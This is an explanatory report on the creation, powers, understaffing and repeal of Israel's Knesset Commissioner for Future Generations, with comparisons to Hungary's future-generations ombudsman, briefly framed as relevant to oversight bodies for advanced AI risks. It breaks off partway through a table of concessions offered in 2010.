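# The Abolition and Weakening of Future-Generations Commissioners in Israel and Hungary

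## What is a future-generations commissioner, and why would a parliament create one?

A future-generations commissioner is a public officer whose legal task is to represent the interests of people not yet born in current government decisions. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created the first such office in 2001, and Hungary's parliament created another in 2007. The Knesset left its post empty when the first term ended in 2006 and repealed the law that created it in 2010. Hungary made its commissioner a deputy inside a general human-rights office in January 2012. Both histories are relevant to designing a public body to watch for severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence, because such a body would also ask politicians to make sacrifices now for people who cannot yet reward them.

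### Costs now, benefits later

Suppose a state pension fund must pay out 100 million in thirty years. If the fund earns 3 per cent a year, the government has to put in about 41 million today. If the actuaries assume 5 per cent instead, the sum drops to about 23 million. A minister who accepts the second assumption frees 18 million for this year's budget, and nobody complains, because no pensioner goes short this year or next. But if the fund then earns only 3 per cent, it will hold about 56 million when the payments fall due, leaving a gap of 44 million. The minister will have left office decades earlier, and a 25-year-old taxpayer who helps to cover the gap will have been born five years after the minister's decision.

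A somewhat optimistic forecast by an honest minister is enough for this to happen, as long as the people who gain from the forecast can vote and many of the people who lose from it cannot.

*Commission for Future Generations*, the Knesset commission's paper about its own work, attributes a deficit crisis in Israel's pension funds to wrong estimates of future trends. The first commissioner, former judge Shlomo Shoham, sat on the steering committee that drew up a new mandatory pension law in response. The explanatory notes to the 2001 law had already listed harm to pension funds, along with pollution and the effects of genetic engineering, among the dangers a commissioner should look for. The drafters thought that politicians attend to whatever worries their voters and hope that the rest will become "the problem of another government or another Knesset". They also mentioned the Millennium Bug,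 which threatened computer systems with two-digit years at the end of 1999, as a problem that someone might have prevented by examining it years earlier.

In *Political Representation of Future Generations*, the philosopher Zwarthoed (2018) argues that decision-makers neglect future generations because they answer mainly to present voters and interest groups, and so are constrained by the electoral cycle. She lists several things that make this worse, including the rising age of the median voter, lobbying by industries with short horizons, and procrastination. Unlike other neglected groups, the unborn cannot organise, strike or wait for the next election. The World Commission on Environment and Development wrote in 1987 that "future generations do not vote, they have no political or financial power".

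The way governments compare costs and benefits can also favour the present. They often discount future sums, reducing them by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. A loss of 1 million a century from now counts as roughly 249,000 today at a rate of 1.4 per cent, and as roughly 4,700 at 5.5 per cent. An official who picks the higher rate has therefore largely decided the outcome before looking at the policy. Economists have not settled which rate is right, and the United Nations, in *Intergenerational solidarity and the needs of future generations* (2013), treated the assumptions behind such calculations as value judgements.

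Zwarthoed notes that in public debate, especially about pensions, "future generations" often means young people who are already alive. A 20-year-old who will pay for today's pension shortfall can vote against it. Nuclear waste is a clearer example than pensions, because plutonium takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity and nearly everyone it might harm has yet to be born. The distinction between young and unborn people mattered somewhat for the offices' work, because they left it vague. Fodor (2013), in *Institutional representation of future generations; successes and barriers*, interviewed representatives of four national institutions, including the Israeli and Hungarian ones, and found that none worked with a precise definition of the people it represented. In practice, they mostly protected natural systems that present people also depend on.

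### Two arguments for an official voice

Zwarthoed distinguishes two arguments for creating a commissioner, one based on justice and the other on democracy. The office would have to meet a different test under each.

According to the argument from justice, each generation owes its successors a fair share of resources and working institutions, so a representative for future generations is worth having only if it makes them more likely to receive these. An office that fails to do so, or whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits, should be abolished. The argument from democracy does not depend on results in the same way. It starts from the principle that everyone whose interests a decision will probably affect should have some part in making it. Many laws will affect people not yet born, so by this reasoning a parliament that hears only the living is not fully legitimate, even if it legislates well.

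Applied literally, the democratic principle would give every future person a vote, through some proxy. Future people will probably outnumber present people by a wide margin, so they would always win. Supporters therefore need a reason to give the unborn some influence but less than equal influence. Creating a commissioner is one way to avoid this difficulty, because the office can speak for future people without changing how votes are distributed. More radical proposals would redistribute votes, for instance by letting parents vote for their children or by weighting ballots by the voter's age.

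There is also a dispute about whether people who do not exist can have rights. Fodor reports the economist Wilfred Beckerman's view that they cannot, because having a right means having something, and someone who does not exist has nothing. Derek Parfit in effect replies with a well-known case in which a walker leaves broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it a hundred years later. It seems odd to excuse the walker just because the child was not yet alive. A parliament probably does not need to settle this argument, because it can accept a duty not to harm future people without deciding who holds the matching right.

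The Israeli politician Dov Khenin made the practical case for the commissioner in November 2010, when the Knesset's House Committee, which handles parliament's own rules and offices, met to discuss repeal. The minutes, *פרוטוקול מס' 127 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2010), record him calling short-termism a structural failure of modern politics and describing the commissioner as an aid to parliament. He pointed out that members could decide against the commissioner's view and had done so. This also shows how little the office could do on its own, because if members' incentives lead them to discount the future, the commissioner has to persuade those same members.

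### The ombudsman model

The drafters of the Israeli law called the new officer an ombudsman. An ombudsman, usually elected by parliament, investigates public bodies and reports on them but usually cannot give binding orders. For example, a citizen who believes a tax office has treated her unfairly can write to the ombudsman, who requests the files, questions the officials and publishes a finding with a recommendation. The tax office may reject the recommendation, but it has to do so in public, perhaps in front of a parliamentary committee. Most of an ombudsman's influence comes from this public exposure.

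The ombudsman model relies on complaints, which people not yet born cannot make. Israel and Hungary dealt with this differently. Israel placed its commissioner inside parliament to read bills before members voted on them. Hungary stayed closer to that model, making its commissioner one of four parliamentary ombudsmen. According to the United Nations, the commissioner took environmental complaints from living citizens and defended the constitutional right to a healthy environment. A Hungarian who complained about a polluting factory nearby was, in a sense, also complaining on behalf of the people who would live there later.

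An officer of this sort may hold four kinds of power. The pension fund can illustrate all of them:

- To be informed: the officer requires the fund to hand over its thirty-year forecast.
- To give an opinion: the officer writes that contributions are too low, and parliament prints a summary with the bill before members vote.
- To delay: the committee has to put off its vote for two months while the officer's staff check the actuaries' assumptions.
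- To go to court: the officer asks a judge to annul the minister's order cutting contributions.

An ombudsman ordinarily relies on information and opinions, which a minister can ignore. A delaying power is harder to ignore because it lets the officer hold up a bill or decision for a time, though not block it for good. Shortly before a recess or an election, a delay of a few weeks can decide whether a bill passes. The United Nations compared the effect of the Israeli commissioner's evaluations to the filibuster in the United States Senate, where members prolong debate to delay or prevent a vote on a bill.

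A lawsuit lets a judge, rather than politicians, make the final decision. It requires standing, the legal right to bring a case, and courts have often been unwilling to grant it on behalf of people who do not yet exist. The Philippine Supreme Court did so in 1993, when it allowed a group of children to challenge logging licences on behalf of themselves and future generations. Israel's 2001 law did not give the commissioner the power to sue.

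### How many votes it takes to remove an office

A future-generations commissioner's powers last only as long as the law that grants them, and some laws take more votes to repeal than others.

An ordinary law is one that a simple majority of those voting can pass or repeal. In the 120-seat Knesset, this can be fewer than half the members. For example, Israel National News reported that a law changing how Israel chooses the commissioner who hears complaints against judges passed by 56 votes to 48, five short of a majority of all members.

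Israel's future-generations commissioner was also established by an ordinary law. In *נציבות הדורות הבאים*, Lior Ackerman and Hadar Garma of Reichman University mistakenly describe the 2001 act as an amendment to a Basic Law, one of the statutes that serve as Israel's constitution. In the English text published by the Knesset commission, the act amends the Knesset Law of 1994, which governs parliament's internal affairs.

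In Hungary, a two-thirds law, called a "cardinal act" since 2012, can be passed or changed only by a two-thirds vote. The law on Hungary's ombudsmen was one. If 300 members were present, 101 opponents could block a change to it, compared with the 150 needed under a simple majority. The two-thirds rule gives real protection against a government with a narrow majority, but almost none against one that holds two thirds of the seats.

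A constitutional provision ranks above both kinds of law. In many countries, changing the constitution also requires an extra step, such as the consent of a second chamber or a referendum. Hungary required no such step, and two thirds of all members of its single-chamber parliament could amend or replace the constitution. The alliance led by the Fidesz party won that many seats in 2010, so it could change both the ombudsman law and the constitution.

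The United Nations named six countries, including Germany and Kenya, whose constitutions refer to future generations, but such a reference does not require a country to keep an officer who represents them. Hungary's present constitution, the Fundamental Law, does provide for a deputy commissioner with this task. The reduced post therefore has a higher legal rank than the independent one had, which is a reason not to judge a post's strength by its legal rank.

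### What happened when

Shoham's term ended in 2006, but the law remained in force with nobody in the post, so the Israeli commission is best described as having lapsed. Many short accounts get this wrong. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, in *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), described a commission that lasted for one term, until 2006, and the United Nations wrote that parliament disbanded it in 2007.

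Committee minutes show that on 23 November 2010 members were still preparing a repeal bill for its first reading. Moshe Gafni, one of the bill's two sponsors, told them that the commissioner's post had been empty for years and that the Knesset was breaking its own law. Ackerman and Garma date the repeal to December 2010. According to the notes to a later Knesset bill to revive the office, *הצעת חוק נציבות הדורות הבאים* (2021), a 2010 amendment abolished it.

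Part of the confusion may come from an earlier attempt at repeal. The Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 45 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2006) lists a repeal bill by another member, Avigdor Itzhaki, on the House Committee's agenda for 30 October 2006. That bill did not end the office. The post was vacant for four years without any vote to abolish it, so the number of votes needed for repeal only partly explains what happened in Israel.

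Writers date Hungary's commissioner to either 2007, when parliament passed the law, or 2008, when the first commissioner took office.

| Date | Country | Event |
|---|---|---|
| November 2000 | Israel | The commissioner bill, which Yosef Lapid initiated, has its first reading |
| March 2001 | Israel | The Knesset passes the law |
| 2006 | Israel | Shoham's term ends and the post lapses |
| 2007 | Hungary | Parliament creates a future-generations ombudsman |
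| 2008 | Hungary | The first commissioner takes office |
| December 2010 | Israel | The Knesset repeals the law |
| 2011 | Hungary | Parliament adopts the Fundamental Law |
| 1 January 2012 | Hungary | The Fundamental Law takes effect; a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights replaces the separate ombudsmen, with a deputy for future generations |
| December 2021 | Israel | Five Knesset members table a bill to revive the office |

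## What could Israel's commissioner do?

Yosef Lapid, the leader of the liberal party Shinui and a new member of the Knesset, tabled the first version of his commissioner bill with five other members on 10 January 2000. There had been no public campaign for such an office. Shoham and Lamay (2006), in their chapter of the *Handbook of Intergenerational Justice*, call its creation a "totally top-down process" and doubt that a campaign group could have managed it. Shoham became the commissioner, and Nira Lamay handled legislation on his staff.

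### From private bill to statute

On 31 July 2000 the Knesset's Constitution, Law and Justice Committee met to vote on sending the bill to its first reading. The minutes, the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 159* (2000), list only two members present, the chair and Lapid himself. Shoham attended as the committee's legal adviser, and later said he had never imagined he would get the post. The Knesset published the bill on 30 October, held the first reading on 21 November and passed the law on 19 March 2001. Its official title is the Knesset's *חוק הכנסת (תיקון מס' 14)* (2001), or Amendment No. 14 to the Knesset Law.

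Besides politicians' short-sightedness, the explanatory notes cited the difficulty of predicting a law's effects. Any law can have unintended effects, and these get harder to predict a generation ahead as technology changes faster. So even a Knesset member who cared a great deal about the future could use help from someone whose job was to look for them.

The office that the Knesset created was much weaker than the one Lapid had first proposed.

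| Matter | Bill of January 2000 | Law of March 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A separate corporation with its own law | A unit inside the Knesset |
| Ministers' regulations | Ministers consult the commissioner before issuing regulations under laws he has marked as relevant | Ministers have no duty to consult him |
| Choice of commissioner | Secret ballot of the whole Knesset | The Speaker, with the House Committee's approval |
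| Term | Seven years, once only | Five years, renewable |
| Removal | Vote of the whole Knesset, after a request by at least 20 members | The Speaker, with the House Committee's agreement, on listed grounds |
| Budget | Set by the Finance Committee on the commissioner's proposal | A separate line in the Knesset's own budget |
| Effects on future generations | A note in every bill before its first reading | No such note |

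Shoham and Lamay think no coalition would have accepted more than an internal body that advised the Knesset and drew on its budget. The duty on ministers was probably the most serious loss. Many government decisions that affect the future never come before parliament as bills, and under the final law the commissioner saw only regulations that a Knesset committee had to approve or discuss. Ministers did not have to show him orders they could issue alone.

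### One bill's path through the Knesset

Under section 34 of the amended law, the Knesset's secretariat had to send the commissioner every bill. He then decided whether each one had "particular relevance for future generations", which section 30 defined as a possible significant effect on them in any of the fields it listed. A bill allowing a town to build a marina on an open stretch of coast would easily have qualified.

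Next he notified the Speaker, who informed the chair of the committee handling the bill. The chair had to invite him to the debates and arrange the date with him, giving him reasonable time to collect data and write an opinion. A summary of the opinion went into the explanatory notes if he gave it before the first reading, or into an appendix to the text that the committee sent to the full Knesset for the final votes if he gave it later. Members would therefore have his objections to the marina in front of them when they voted.

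A committee could also agree on changes with the commissioner in advance, in which case he did not have to submit an opinion, according to a flow chart by the Knesset Commission for Future Generations. For example, the marina's sponsors might accept a smaller building site to avoid having a critical opinion attached to their bill.

A Knesset committee did not have to adopt the commissioner's advice or give reasons for rejecting it, but it had to discuss any report he wrote on a subject in its field. The full Knesset had to debate his annual report. He could also attend any committee meeting, though he needed the chair's permission if the law made the debate secret. Shoham explained that the Knesset's research centre could supply facts but could not take a position, whereas the law required him to take one.

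### "Reasonable time" as a delaying power

The commissioner could delay a bill because the law required the committee chair to give him "reasonable time" to prepare, and the committee could not finish with the bill until he was ready. The law did not mention delay, so Shoham and Lamay call this an implied authority to delay legislation.

The committee chair decided how much time was reasonable. The commission's English translation allows reasonable time "at his discretion", which could mean the commissioner's discretion or the chair's, but the Hebrew clearly gives it to the chair. The chair could therefore offer three days even if the commissioner asked for three weeks.

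Even a few days could be enough at budget time. Israeli governments submit the budget with a long bill, known as the Arrangements Law, that changes or postpones many other laws. If the Knesset has not passed the budget by March, it must dissolve and call an election. A chair who gave the commissioner extra time on a budget-related bill would therefore have put every member's seat at risk, and Shoham and Lamay admit that using the power could antagonise both coalition and opposition. They say that Shoham used it rarely and only behind the scenes.

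One example concerns a law to integrate children with special needs into ordinary schools. The government wanted to postpone it for a few years to keep within its spending plans. Shoham argued in committee that the later costs would far exceed the saving, which was less than 1 per cent of the budget. He put the cost at 150,000 shekels a year for each child who dropped out of ordinary schooling into special education. He also told officials that he would, if necessary, ask the chair for time to write a fuller opinion. With the vote on the 2003 budget only days away, the government gave up the postponement.

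The threat may have worked, but Shoham later credited a joint effort with members of Likud, the ruling party, for getting the integration law out of the Arrangements Law. He said this in February 2004, when he reported to the House Committee's subcommittee on his office (Knesset, *פרוטוקול מס' 2*, 2004). That success did not settle the matter. He told the subcommittee that he had worked on the law again during the government's economic plan of July 2003, and that the High Court was now pressing the government to carry it out.

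The World Future Council, a foundation that promotes institutions of this kind, argues that the commission had an informal veto over law-making, according to NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations (2001-2006) (NCFG)*, an entry in a directory of sustainable-development bodies. However, the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 3* (2004) records Shoham telling the subcommittee that August that he had no veto and could only ask for a delay in certain situations. He added that an unelected official must not have a veto, although he thought his right to intervene in legislation was among the strongest that any unelected person held.

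Shoham's description fits the law better. A veto holder can stop a bill at any time of year without anyone's permission, but the commissioner needed a cooperative committee chair and a deadline that the government could not move. The United Nations' comparison with the American filibuster has the same weakness, since senators do not need a committee chair to give them time to filibuster. Outside the budget season, a government could probably wait for the commissioner's opinion and then pass the bill anyway. The power may still have felt like a veto to an official with four days left to pass a budget.

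### The right to demand information

Section 35 let the commissioner demand any information, document or report he needed from any body that the State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, inspects. These bodies included ministries, local authorities, state companies and many institutions that the state partly runs, and they had to comply. Ordinary members of the Knesset had no such right and, according to Shoham and Lamay, often lacked information about what ministries were doing.

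The minister responsible for a body could refuse the commissioner's request for information if disclosure might endanger state security, foreign relations or public safety. If part of a document was harmless, the commissioner was still entitled to that part. He could not obtain anything that another law forbade the body to disclose. Section 35 provided no appeal against a refusal, so the minister in charge of the body also judged whether the danger was real. "Public safety" was broad enough to include some of the hazards a commissioner would most want to ask about.

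Shoham used the power to demand data that agencies did not want to publish and were not required to. This included monitoring results on polluted water sources and the internal records of a committee that approved experiments involving genetic intervention in people. The most dramatic case concerned a state-owned electrochemical plant that closed in 2004. It had contaminated its surroundings, and most of its workers turned out to have related diseases. Shoham asked for the workers' medical files, the safety rules that managers had used since the 1970s and the environment ministry's inspection reports. The government was not dealing with the matter, so he gave the information to the press. A public campaign followed, and eventually some form of legal action.

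In that case, an advisory office that could not punish anyone achieved more than it could have by writing an opinion. But the workers were living people, and many had already been ill for years.

### Twelve fields, without defence

The law listed the commissioner's fields as environment, natural resources, science, development, education, health, the economy, demography, planning and building, quality of life, technology and law. The Constitution, Law and Justice Committee could add any other matter with a considerable influence on future generations. Defence and foreign affairs were not on the list. Shoham and Lamay concede that leaving them out might have alienated people in a country whose politics revolve around defence, but they think it helped the office stay out of party quarrels.

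The list was too broad to show the commissioner where to start. At the subcommittee's first meeting, in June 2003, Shoham said that every subject in the Knesset could be said to concern future generations (Knesset, *פרוטוקול מס' 1*, 2003). He looked for matters that were distinctively theirs. Inbal Gavrieli, one of the two members present, suggested irreversibility as the test. She said that if the campaign for the integration law had failed, campaigners could have won it in the next budget year, but nobody could undo the damage to a coastline. She saw future generations as an environmental subject almost by definition.

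The subcommittee's chair, Omri Sharon, disagreed. He thought education and the character of society influenced the future much more, even though they were harder to measure. Gavrieli's test gives a small office a reason to decline some issues, but it would also exclude slow failures that a parliament could reverse in any year but never does. Shoham kept working on both kinds of problem, with more attention to open land because building on it is so hard to reverse.

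### Who controlled the office

The House Committee had a role in nearly everything that affected the commissioner's position. Its chair led a six-member public committee that screened candidates. The other members were the chairs of the science and state control committees and three academics chosen by the House Committee. The panel had to propose at least two candidates, each backed by at least four members. The Speaker then chose one, subject to the House Committee's approval.

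Candidates needed a degree and five years' experience in one of the listed fields, and could not have been active in a political party in the previous two years. The commissioner served for five years and could be reappointed by the Speaker, so a commissioner who wanted another term had some reason not to annoy the Speaker. Lapid's single seven-year term would have removed that reason.

The commissioner was fairly secure during his term. The Speaker could remove him only with the House Committee's agreement, after hearing his side, and only for conduct unfit for the position, permanent incapacity or a serious conviction.

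The law's rules for the end of a term were much looser. The Speaker was to appoint the next commissioner between 90 and 30 days before a term ended, but only "if at all possible". If the post fell vacant, a substitute the Speaker had chosen from the commissioner's staff was to take over all his powers until a successor arrived. The law had no provision for what would happen if the Speaker appointed nobody, and after 2006 the post stayed empty.

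The commissioner also depended on parliament for money and staff. He had his own line in the Knesset's budget, which made his funding visible, but the House Committee decided how many people he could employ and on what terms.

### Three half-time posts

Shoham took office on 1 January 2002. That year the government was cutting welfare spending while parliament's own budget grew, and journalists treated the new commission as a luxury. Members of parliament soon proposed one bill to reduce its powers and another to abolish it. Shoham thought his grand title invited cynicism and would have preferred "commissioner for sustainable development".

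The commissioner asked an organisational consultant what staff he needed, and took what he considered a fairly minimal plan to the House Committee. By his account, members replied that the country was under siege and had no money, and that he only wanted to look after his own bureau and an official car, though he told the subcommittee that he did not have a car.

In June 2003 the commissioner's professional staff filled three half-time posts. One person covered the environment, another covered education and health, and the third coordinated everything else. That came to one and a half full-time posts for twelve fields, in an office that received every bill tabled in the Knesset. Nobody was formally in charge of the economy. The House Committee later agreed to four more half-time posts but refused him a legal intern, whom he requested again in February 2004.

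Shoham said he could not have done a hundredth of what he did without volunteers from research bodies such as the Technion and Tel Aviv University. Sharon warned him that such bodies might steer the office towards their own views. Shoham answered that he heard several opinions on each subject and often rejected the advice he was offered. According to Shoham and Lamay, civil servants also used the office. An official who could not approach the Knesset directly could bring an idea to the commissioner, who might turn it into an amendment.

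Shoham did not say at any of the three subcommittee meetings in 2003 and 2004 how much the office cost in total or how many opinions it had issued. His reports listed subjects and commented on how the larger disputes had gone. That makes it hard to judge the office by its output, or to tell whether members' complaints about its cost were justified.

### What Shoham achieved

Pensions were the subject closest to the law's original purpose. Shoham told the subcommittee in 2003 that the state had taken 137 billion shekels from the next generation through the deficit in the pension funds. Eight months later he put the figure at 147 billion. He liked to cite a note in which David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, asked for a national convention centre to be built with money from a workers' pension fund.

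Besides working on the mandatory pension law, Shoham supported the government's decision to raise the retirement age. He was probably useful here, but the finance minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was already pushing the reform himself. Shoham was still concerned that some people might retire with too little and become a burden on the public.

Shoham faced more resistance over the Mediterranean coast. In June 2003 he said that having no coastal law would be better than having one without a clause making the beaches public property. The state feared claims from people who already held building rights. Shoham was willing to let them keep those rights in exchange for a firm limit on future building. In February 2004 he complained that the government was retreating, which Sharon disputed.

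In 2004 the Knesset passed a coastal protection law whose stated aims included preserving the coast for present and future generations. Much of the protection depended on a special committee. Shoham's office warned that most ministries, and local authorities that profited from the coast, would want to ease the limits on building. It asked for planners, marine biologists, environmental groups and members of the public to balance them. Shoham and Lamay present this as crucial advice but do not say whether the Knesset took it.

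He claimed a clearer victory on the railways. When the Knesset separated the railway from the ports authority, he argued that the new company should keep its assets and use them to expand. He said this left the company with more than 5 billion shekels, and told the subcommittee "with pride" that his office had secured the clause, though he acknowledged that the chair of the Economics Committee had taken his side. Sharon was less impressed, and pointed out that the ports' profits had been paying for much of the railway.

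In education, Shoham supported a bill that would require every bill to specify its effect on children. It was proposed by Tamar Gozansky, who chaired the Knesset's committee on the rights of the child, and was similar to the note on future generations that Lapid's colleagues had dropped from their own law. Gozansky's bill passed, and Shoham then supervised its use in the Knesset. He could take up such causes because the 2001 law did not define future generations. His office counted them from "the next baby to be born tomorrow morning", and in practice it also defended children already at school.

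His broadest claim concerned the Arrangements Law of December 2003. His office had objected to about ten items, including changes to child allowances, public housing and a fund for children at risk. He said that roughly 80 per cent had been resolved, but that his office could not take all the credit. In the same meeting he remarked that the Treasury sometimes put proposals into the bill intending to take them out later. If some of the ten items were proposals of that kind, the 80 per cent figure overstates his office's influence.

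Shoham also had clear failures. On his recommendation, members proposed a Basic Law on sustainable development. Ministers wanted the word "Basic" removed, Shoham agreed, and the weaker version was still before a ministerial committee in August 2004. He also tried to interest the minister Meir Sheetrit in a five-year budget. Shoham said that Sheetrit laughed and offered five days, though when he retold the story six months later, he said the offer was five months.

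Nearly all of this comes from Shoham or from people who worked for him. Minutes of other committees confirm that he attended their meetings. The Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 16* (2003), for example, records his presence at a debate on the constitutional rules for the state economy. But attendance is weak evidence of influence. Testimony from his opponents is somewhat better evidence, since they had no reason to flatter him. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development cites research by Teschner (2013) in which Knesset members complained that the commission had too much authority to interfere in their work, which they probably would not have done if everyone had ignored it.

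Even Sharon, who was friendly to the office, wanted it to have a narrower role than Shoham did. He told Shoham in August 2004 that the commission should check where others were leading the country, not try to lead it. Shoham replied that the law let him recommend anything he saw fit, and that he could not change the country's direction if he only reacted to bills. Sharon was the only subcommittee member listed as present at that meeting, as he had been at the February meeting.

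## Why did the Knesset leave the post empty in 2006 and repeal it in 2010?

The post fell vacant because the Speaker of the Knesset, Dalia Itzik, chose not to look for a second commissioner. On 30 October 2006, when the House Committee took up Avigdor Itzhaki's bill to abolish the office, she complained that it cost too much and gave members too little. Four years later Yariv Levin and Moshe Gafni, who objected to the office in principle, brought the same committee another repeal bill, which became law.

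### A search that never began

Shoham started work in January 2002, but his five-year term legally ran from his appointment, which Ruhama Avraham, the House Committee's chair, dated to November 2001. According to the Knesset minutes, Itzik gave 28 November 2006 as the formal end of his term. The Speaker was supposed to appoint a successor at least 30 days before that, and Shelly Yachimovich, a Labor member who wanted to keep the office, said the deadline had been 28 October. When the committee met on 30 October, there was still no panel to screen candidates.

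Yachimovich at first blamed Avraham, because the House Committee's chair also leads that panel. Avraham replied that only the Speaker could set it up, and that Itzik had wanted to reorganise the office instead. Itzik said that after becoming Speaker that spring, she had consulted other members and some of the law's authors and concluded that nothing justified keeping the office. She also said that summer's war had left people little time for the matter. The war might explain a delay of some weeks, but it does not explain why she was now asking the committee to speed up the repeal.

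A private member's bill normally had to wait 45 days before its first vote, and Itzhaki wanted the committee to waive the wait. Itzik supported him because, she said, by the end of the 45 days the law would require her to appoint a commissioner, though Yachimovich thought the law already required her to.

### Why the safeguards failed

The Knesset's 2001 law required the Speaker to set up the screening panel, choose one of its candidates, and name a substitute from the commissioner's staff. These steps should have kept the post filled, but nobody else could take them if the Speaker did not. The House Committee could reject the Speaker's candidate but could not put forward its own.

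A substitute could take over only if the Speaker had named one. On paper, this was the best protection, because a Speaker could not have closed the office simply by waiting if a substitute was in place. Reuven Rivlin, Itzik's predecessor, told the committee that a temporary commissioner could serve while the Knesset reviewed the law. Avraham doubted that it was right to appoint someone and then remove them in a reorganisation.

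Itzik promised that the office's staff would move to other jobs. According to Ackerman and Garma, some did, while others were dismissed. Their departure made the vacancy harder to fill, because the law allowed the Speaker to choose a substitute only from the commissioner's employees.

An outsider might have asked the High Court to order an appointment, since Israeli courts hear petitions about officials who neglect a legal duty. Nobody at the 2006 or 2010 meeting mentioned such a petition.

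### What members said in 2006

Itzhaki chaired the governing coalition and had previously run the prime minister's office. He told the committee that he agreed with the principle of the office and did not want to criticise its staff. But he had made little use of its work, and he doubted that a retired judge was the right person to represent future generations. He had also found 5 million shekels allocated to the office in the Knesset's budget for the coming year. He proposed repealing the law at once and writing a better one soon afterwards. If the Knesset appointed a new commissioner first, he argued, it would have to keep the arrangement for another five years.

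Rivlin also had reservations about the office, but he plainly doubted that the better law would ever pass. He wanted members to revise the existing law while it was still in force. The Knesset never passed a replacement.

Shoham attended although he was already on pre-retirement leave. He put the cost at 2.3 million shekels, for six posts including his own. Nissim Ze'ev of Shas, an ultra-Orthodox party, asked how to reconcile that with Itzhaki's figure of 5 million. Avraham told him to ask the Knesset officials in the room, but no answer appears in the minutes.

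Shoham later told the Knesset that his office had produced 145 opinions and position papers in five years, or 29 a year. Each would have cost about 79,000 shekels if the annual budget was 2.3 million, or about 172,000 if it was 5 million. These figures are rough, because the staff did other work as well and the budget may have changed from year to year, but they show how much the argument about value for money depended on the size of the budget, which nobody had settled.

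Yaakov Margi, also of Shas, asked for Shoham and his staff to leave so that members could speak freely. Zehava Gal-On of the left-wing party Meretz protested that lobbyists were allowed to stay for debates that affected their clients. Avraham told Shoham to leave anyway, so Shoham could not answer what Itzik said next.

Itzik called the cost intolerable and complained about salaries, offices and outside advisers' fees. She said she had never received a paper from the office in her 14 years as a member. But the office had existed for less than five of those years, and its opinions went to committees or into the papers attached to bills, where a member could easily miss them. David Azoulay of Shas gave stronger evidence. He had hardly used the office even as chair of the Interior Committee, which handled much environmental legislation, though he often used the Knesset's research centre.

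Rivlin gave a reason to discount such complaints when he said that the Knesset had created the office to stand up to its members, not to help them. If so, members who found it useless may have wanted help it was not meant to give. Yachimovich agreed that the office needed reform, but she thought its real weakness was a lack of authority, since nothing obliged members to consider its work.

Earlier that morning, Itzik had persuaded another member to withdraw a request to rush a bill that would have let 80 members expel a colleague, saying the bill needed study. In the same debate, Dov Khenin had argued that the committee should never waive the waiting period for bills about the rules of politics or the Knesset's own working methods. The committee still waived it for Itzhaki's bill, by 15 votes to 4.

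The bill never became law, but this made little difference to its supporters because Shoham left and nobody replaced him.

### Gafni's complaint

On 23 November 2010, when the post had been empty for almost four years, the committee debated a bill to cancel the chapter of the Knesset Law on the commissioner. Levin, a Likud member, had proposed the one-line bill and chaired the debate. The bill had already passed its preliminary reading, and Gafni recalled that only a few members had opposed it.

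Gafni belonged to United Torah Judaism, another ultra-Orthodox party, and had voted against the original law. According to the Knesset minutes, he said that elected members could hardly act any more without someone looking over their shoulders. He argued that a legal adviser tells a committee what would be unconstitutional, the State Comptroller may then examine its work, and somebody who lost the argument in committee may petition the High Court, whose judges are unelected. He said that even after a unanimous vote, he and other committee chairs tried to guess who at the table would sue. He thought that members had lost so much standing that democracy itself was in danger, and he did not want to add a commissioner to those already overseeing them.

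Gafni disliked the title as well. The Hebrew word for commissioner, *natziv*, also referred to the High Commissioner who governed Palestine under British rule. He joked that the Knesset should ask Britain's prime minister to send one.

A commissioner had much less power over members than most of the bodies Gafni listed. The High Court can strike down a law, whereas the commissioner could only comment on it and perhaps delay it. Gafni might have answered that a critical opinion could still help someone challenge a law in court, but Shoham said that this had never happened in his five years.

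Gafni also argued that the Knesset was breaking its own law by leaving the post empty, and so had to repeal that law. But appointing a commissioner would also have ended the breach. By his reasoning, a Speaker could create the grounds for abolishing an office by refusing to fill it.

Rachel Adatto of Kadima, then the largest opposition party, gave a friendlier reason for repeal. She said that in ten years Israel had acquired a strong environment ministry, active green groups and many Knesset members who cared about the environment. She sat on an environmental committee with Khenin and Nitzan Horowitz of Meretz. The committee had recently visited the Adullam region to examine plans to extract oil from shale, and she saw nothing a commissioner could have added.

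Adatto's argument covered only part of the office's work. Shoham replied that the office dealt with the economy and society as well as the environment, and gave pensions as an example. Khenin and Horowitz sat on the same committee as Adatto and still wanted a commissioner. Keen members can also lose their seats, and the next Knesset may have fewer of them.

### The research centre as a rival

Nearly everyone at the 2010 meeting praised the Knesset's Research and Information Center. It had grown quickly, and journalists now quoted its papers. It also had a legal right to demand information, which had once been among the commissioner's main advantages. Avraham Michaeli of Shas thought the Knesset could not justify paying for two such bodies.

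Horowitz pointed out that the centre waited for members to ask it questions, while a commissioner could raise a problem that nobody had noticed. Levin agreed that the centre should be able to start work on its own initiative. He offered to state in a note to the bill that the committee would consider giving the centre some of the commissioner's tasks.

They disagreed about the other difference, which was that the centre, unlike the commissioner, could not take a position. Levin preferred the centre for this reason. He gave the example of a railway to Eilat, Israel's southernmost city. Researchers could tell him what the line might cost, how much freight it might carry and whether people would move to the city. He would then weigh these by his own priorities and argue with Horowitz, who had different ones. He did not want an official to tell him that the railway was right for future generations.

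Shoham thought an expert could do much more than supply facts without telling members how to vote. He said that extending present trends was only a small part of studying the future. An expert could also warn where a decision might lead and leave the choice to members. Naor Yerushalmi, who headed an umbrella group of environmental organisations, compared the office to a unit in Israeli military intelligence. The army had created the unit after the 1973 Yom Kippur War, and its unofficial name came from an Aramaic phrase for arguing the opposite. It gave its own view of the available information.

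Yerushalmi's comparison helps explain why more research might not be enough. A research centre can answer every question correctly and still miss a danger that no member has asked about. But an army unit of this kind advises commanders in private, while the commissioner's advice was public, which bothered Levin most.

Ackerman and Garma write that a compromise in 2010 moved the commission's staff and research work to the centre. They also write that the employees changed jobs or were dismissed after Shoham's term ended, which is hard to reconcile with a transfer of staff in 2010. Some may have joined the centre before then. The centre did not take over the commission's job of making recommendations.

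### The offers that Levin turned down

Shoham and his allies spent much of the 2010 meeting offering to shrink the office. The national student union and the green groups had also drafted a compromise, and Horowitz presented part of it.

| Complaint | Concession | Who offered it |
|---|---|---|
| The commissioner can delay bills | Repeal that clause | Shoham |
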